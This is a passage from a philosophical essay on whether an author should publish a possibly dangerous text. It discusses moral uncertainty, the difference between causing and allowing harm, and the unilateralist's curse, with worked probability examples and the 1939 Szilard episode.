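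Combining these reasons with unclear consequences is harder. Suppose the author gives a weight of 0.9 to a view that counts only consequences and 0.1 to a view on which breaking her promise is as bad as the loss of one life. If she adds the two weighted values, the value of publishing ranges from 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.1 = −0.62 to 0.9 × 2.4 + 0.1 = 2.26. This range still includes zero, so the unclear consequences make the whole sum unclear.

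DiGiovanni proposes applying bracketing to moral views as well as to people. A view that can't rank two acts gives no reason to object to either, so the author can set it aside and decide based on her promise. Impartial Partially points out that this reasoning is behind the bottom-up version, although DiGiovanni's own rule for moral views is top-down. The proposal fits the common idea that someone who can't tell which act has better consequences should at least keep her word. But it doesn't help an author with a single q of 0.505 who believes that 10¹⁶ lives are at stake. By her calculation, publishing saves 100,000 lives in expectation, and a promise to withhold the essay would have to outweigh that.

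Many people also think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose the author gives harms caused by her essay k times the weight of its benefits. She should then publish only if q is above k/(1 + k). If k is 2, which is a fairly modest weighting, the threshold is two thirds. That is above the top of her range, so she should not publish under any of her functions, even though the consequences alone left the choice open.

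She may doubt that this distinction applies to her. An attacker who used the essay would be responsible for his own decision, and many people would not say that an author who published a general warning had killed anyone. The distinction also demands too much if it covers every remote consequence, as Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Paralysis Argument*. Every trip to the shops will eventually cause some deaths and prevent others by changing who is born, so someone who gave more weight to the deaths she causes than to those she prevents would have to do as little as possible. The author could avoid this by giving extra weight only to harms she can specifically foresee, such as an attack that uses a method her essay explains, and not to those caused by an unknown dictator in the 22nd century.

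### When several people could publish

Other people may also have thought of writing this essay. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), study cases in which any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. In one of their examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference.

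Suppose five people independently consider publishing a text that would in fact do harm, and each has an even chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The text stays unpublished only if all five judge correctly, so it appears with probability

1 − (1/2)⁵ ≈ 97 per cent

None of the five needs to be reckless or selfish for this to happen, because whoever has the most favourable opinion makes the decision. The optimizer's curse is similar, in that the draft with the most exaggerated estimate tends to be chosen.

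Physicists faced a choice of this kind in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues not to publish measurements suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and Szilard's colleagues in New York then published theirs. The episode shows how one group can end secrecy that others want to keep. Publishing may still have been the right choice, because the results also alerted governments that were at risk from a German bomb.

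Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group does about as well as it would if it decided together. For example, suppose each of the five has a 40 per cent chance of misjudging a text. Each text is equally likely to be helpful, saving 8 lives in expectation, or harmful, causing 8 deaths in expectation.

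| Who decides | Harmful texts published | Helpful texts published | Average gain per text, in lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 92% | 99% | 0.27 |
| One person, chosen beforehand | 40% | 60% | 0.80 |
| A majority of the five | 32% | 68% | 1.46 |
| All five must agree | 1% | 8% | 0.27 |

Letting any one of the five publish alone is worse than letting one of them, chosen at random, decide. A majority vote works best because it uses all five judgements. Requiring everyone to agree works as poorly as letting anyone publish, because one mistaken person can then suppress a helpful text.

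Even without a vote, an author who learns that others have considered the same text and rejected it can use their decisions as evidence. If she starts with even odds and her judgement is right 60 per cent of the time, a judgement in favour of the text raises her q to 0.6. If she then learns that four equally reliable people independently decided against it, her q falls to about 0.23.

This reasoning applies only if the others considered the text. If no specialist has thought of the essay, their silence isn't evidence that it is dangerous. The author can find out by asking a few of them. They may also explain why they stayed silent, which is more useful than a vote because she can check whether the reason applies to her draft.

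The case for deferring to a group also weakens if its members make the same mistakes. Five specialists who learned from the same teacher may be hardly more reliable than one, and officials may all prefer silence because the essay would embarrass them. Always following the majority would also suppress useful warnings from people who disagree with their profession. And if several people have already published the same idea, withholding one more essay will do little to contain it.
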